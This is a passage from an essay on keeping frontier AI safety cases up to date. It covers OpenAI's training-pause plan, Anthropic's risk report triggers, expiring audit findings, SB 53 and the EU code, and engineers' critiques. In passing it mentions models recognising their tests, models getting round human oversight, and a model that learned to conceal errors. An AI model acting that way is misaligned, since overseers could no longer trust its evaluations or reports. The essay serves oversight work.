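If the records still exist, the developer can search old tests for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it, so a search that finds nothing does not fully restore confidence in the old results.

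### OpenAI's plan to pause training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of ability brings new complexity.

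A safety case required before training is harder to write than one for release, because it has to cover a model that becomes more capable during the run rather than a finished one. Test results from the start of the run may not apply by the end, so the developer also needs to decide when to repeat the tests.

卜 describes how the review is supposed to work. After the safety case is complete, a colleague writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

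Once training is under way, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run when somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Engineers would then assess the damage without the model becoming more capable under an argument that might no longer hold.

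This second rule works only if each safety case records what its run depends on, such as the computing environment. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports a related requirement that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including its use to generate training data or score other models' outputs. A fault in one model can therefore cast doubt on the safety cases for several others, even if those models passed all their own tests.

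The written dissent gives somebody the task of finding fault, a task nobody had in the Nimrod review. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. IT之家 also reports that the senior leaders responsible for a training run should answer for its safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but perhaps also to avoid admitting that a case they approved is no longer valid. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them.

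### When Anthropic revises its risk reports

Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and for most of the recent versions it has also provided a copy with the changes marked. The policy requires Risk Reports, which combine evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour with an account of the safeguards and an overall assessment of risk. These reports are the closest thing in the policy to a regularly updated safety case. The table shows when version 3.4 requires new information.

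| Event | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Time passes | A new Risk Report every three to six months |
| The company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks |
| The company determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed | An analysis within 30 days |
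| Safeguards change from those in the last report | An account of noteworthy changes, generally in the next report |

Each Risk Report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A modestly improved model released just after that date might therefore not appear in one for about seven months. In the meantime, readers would have its system card, a document Anthropic publishes with each new model.

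The rule for newly released models depends on a comparison of abilities, so it does not require an early update if researchers find that an old evaluation was flawed or that a model recognised its tests. A series of small improvements might not trigger an update either. System cards count as public analysis, so the baseline can rise with each release, and each model may fall short of being "significantly" more capable than the last.

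Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

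### Versions of a policy and versions of an argument

A policy sets out what a developer intends to do and expects to show, while a safety argument gives reasons to believe a claim about a particular model's safety. If a developer marks the changes in its policy, readers can see how its intentions have changed, but not whether the safety argument for any model still holds.

In early February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, either a model has to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has to double, plausibly because of automation. The sentence "this model has not crossed the AI research threshold" is therefore a much weaker claim under the later policy. The change did not simply remove a safeguard, because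 misalignment risks now have their own threshold. But anyone who reuses the old sentence needs to know which definition it refers to.

In a versioned argument, each claim would link to one definition and to the test results for one model. If the definition changed, the claim would be suspect until somebody reviewed it. Anthropic's log of policy changes includes an example of the opposite problem. In 2024, the company replaced its tests of autonomy while its policy still specified the earlier placeholder tasks. It believed the new tests were better, and later clarified the policy.

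Risk Reports partly fill this gap because Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report. The policy does not require Anthropic to mark which claims, assumptions and test results have changed, so a reader who wants to know whether a conclusion still depends on the same evaluation may have to compare two long reports by hand.

### Audit findings that expire

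*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. It warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that each finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors would also time each review according to how quickly its subject changes.

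| Subject | Timing of the review |
|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture, which change slowly | Periodic in-depth assessments |
| Major changes, such as a new model or a serious incident | A review after each event |
| The behaviour and settings of the service, which can change at any time | Continuous automated monitoring |

Suppose auditors find that a company's staff review every high-priority alert within an hour, on the assumption that there are at most 200 alerts a day. If the number reaches 400, the finding lapses. The claim may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until the auditors have checked again.

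The proposal has the same aim as dynamic safety cases, but puts an outside auditor in charge of the findings. Automatic expiry suits assumptions about things software can measure, such as the number of alerts. A new research paper could invalidate the assumption that the model did not recognise its tests, but a person would have to notice the paper and connect it to the finding.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, so they might learn that an assumption had failed only if the company reported it. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Another practical question is what should happen to a model in public use when a finding lapses. Companies would have a reason to keep their assumptions vague if every lapse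 meant withdrawing the model, but little reason to hurry the next review if a lapse had no consequences.

### Update duties in California and the European Union

Two sets of rules now require developers of frontier models to keep certain documents up to date. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Both distinguish a company-wide policy, called a framework, from reports on individual models. The table covers the duties of large developers.

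| Subject | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide framework | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Assess at least once a year |
| Report on a model | Publish by the time a new or substantially modified model is released | Send to the EU's AI Office when the model is released; for the most capable models, update at least every six months, with some exceptions |
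| Trigger for an early update | Release of a substantially modified model | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risks |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Include relevant internal use in the risk assessment |

The code's requirement for early updates comes closest to maintaining a safety argument. Events that trigger an early update include a change in the model's abilities or tools, a serious incident, and a development that casts doubt on the evaluations. A developer could therefore have to update its report if it discovers that the model recognised its tests, even if the model has not changed. Under SB 53, that discovery alone would not require a new report on the model. The code also asks developers to state in advance the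 foreseeable conditions under which their reasons would no longer hold, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework covers released models, and some internal ones where there is a risk of a model getting round human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will consider at least every six months whether to update its EU reports on its most capable models. It also has to revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk.

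### The critique from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the existing sketches of frontier safety cases. Habli also co-wrote the proposal for dynamic safety cases. The three point out that proponents of frontier safety cases cite the method's record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That record supports the new safety cases only if developers also adopt the practices behind it.

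Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that the sketches start too late. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is withdrawn. Most frontier sketches focus on whether to release a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They warn that safety cases written this way could become "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision already made.

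A safety case is easier to update if it records why the developer chose the training data and the reward. If a released model turns out to have learned to conceal errors, for example, engineers can use that record to find which decision to revisit and which other models it affected. They would have little to trace if the case contained only tests of the finished model.

Some of the other criticisms are less convincing. Feakins and colleagues object that, in the 2024 cyber template, evidence directly supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. GSN allows this arrangement. But a claim of no risk goes far beyond a set of test results, so readers need to see the developer's reasoning. The researchers also object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because the stages affect one another. But engineers have long divided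 safety cases into modules, and a separate case could work if it recorded everything that later stages relied on.

The critique seems to have received no direct reply, although earlier and later work addresses some of its points. The AI Security Institute had already described its template as a proof of concept that covers only some of the relevant arguments, and said that a full case would also cover matters such as safety culture and staff training. This addresses the criticism that the template is incomplete, but not that it starts too late. OpenAI's guidelines do more to address the timing by requiring documentation before training continues.

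Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, questions whether the established methods work for advanced AI at all. Long is a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community. Engineers normally argue that a system is safe under stated operating conditions, and usually focus on its intended use. This suits a vehicle that drives on city streets at up to 30 km/h. A general-purpose model has no comparably short list of conditions, and the cyber template is entirely about misuse. Long argues that applying the methods to advanced AI soon raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems.

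*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, argues more directly against using safety cases to decide when AI development should slow down. One reason is that dangers can arise before release, for example if somebody steals the methods for building a model. Another is that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover also expects that auditors will have to judge complicated arguments without clear principles and under pressure to approve them.

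Westover and the York researchers both fear that safety cases will become a formality. Feakins and colleagues want developers to write better cases and start them earlier, while Westover prefers limits that do not depend on a safety case, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research. If Westover is right, a developer whose inability argument has failed may have nothing adequate to replace it with. An accurate update would then leave the main claim unsupported. Under a rule like OpenAI's, training would stay paused until someone found a better argument.
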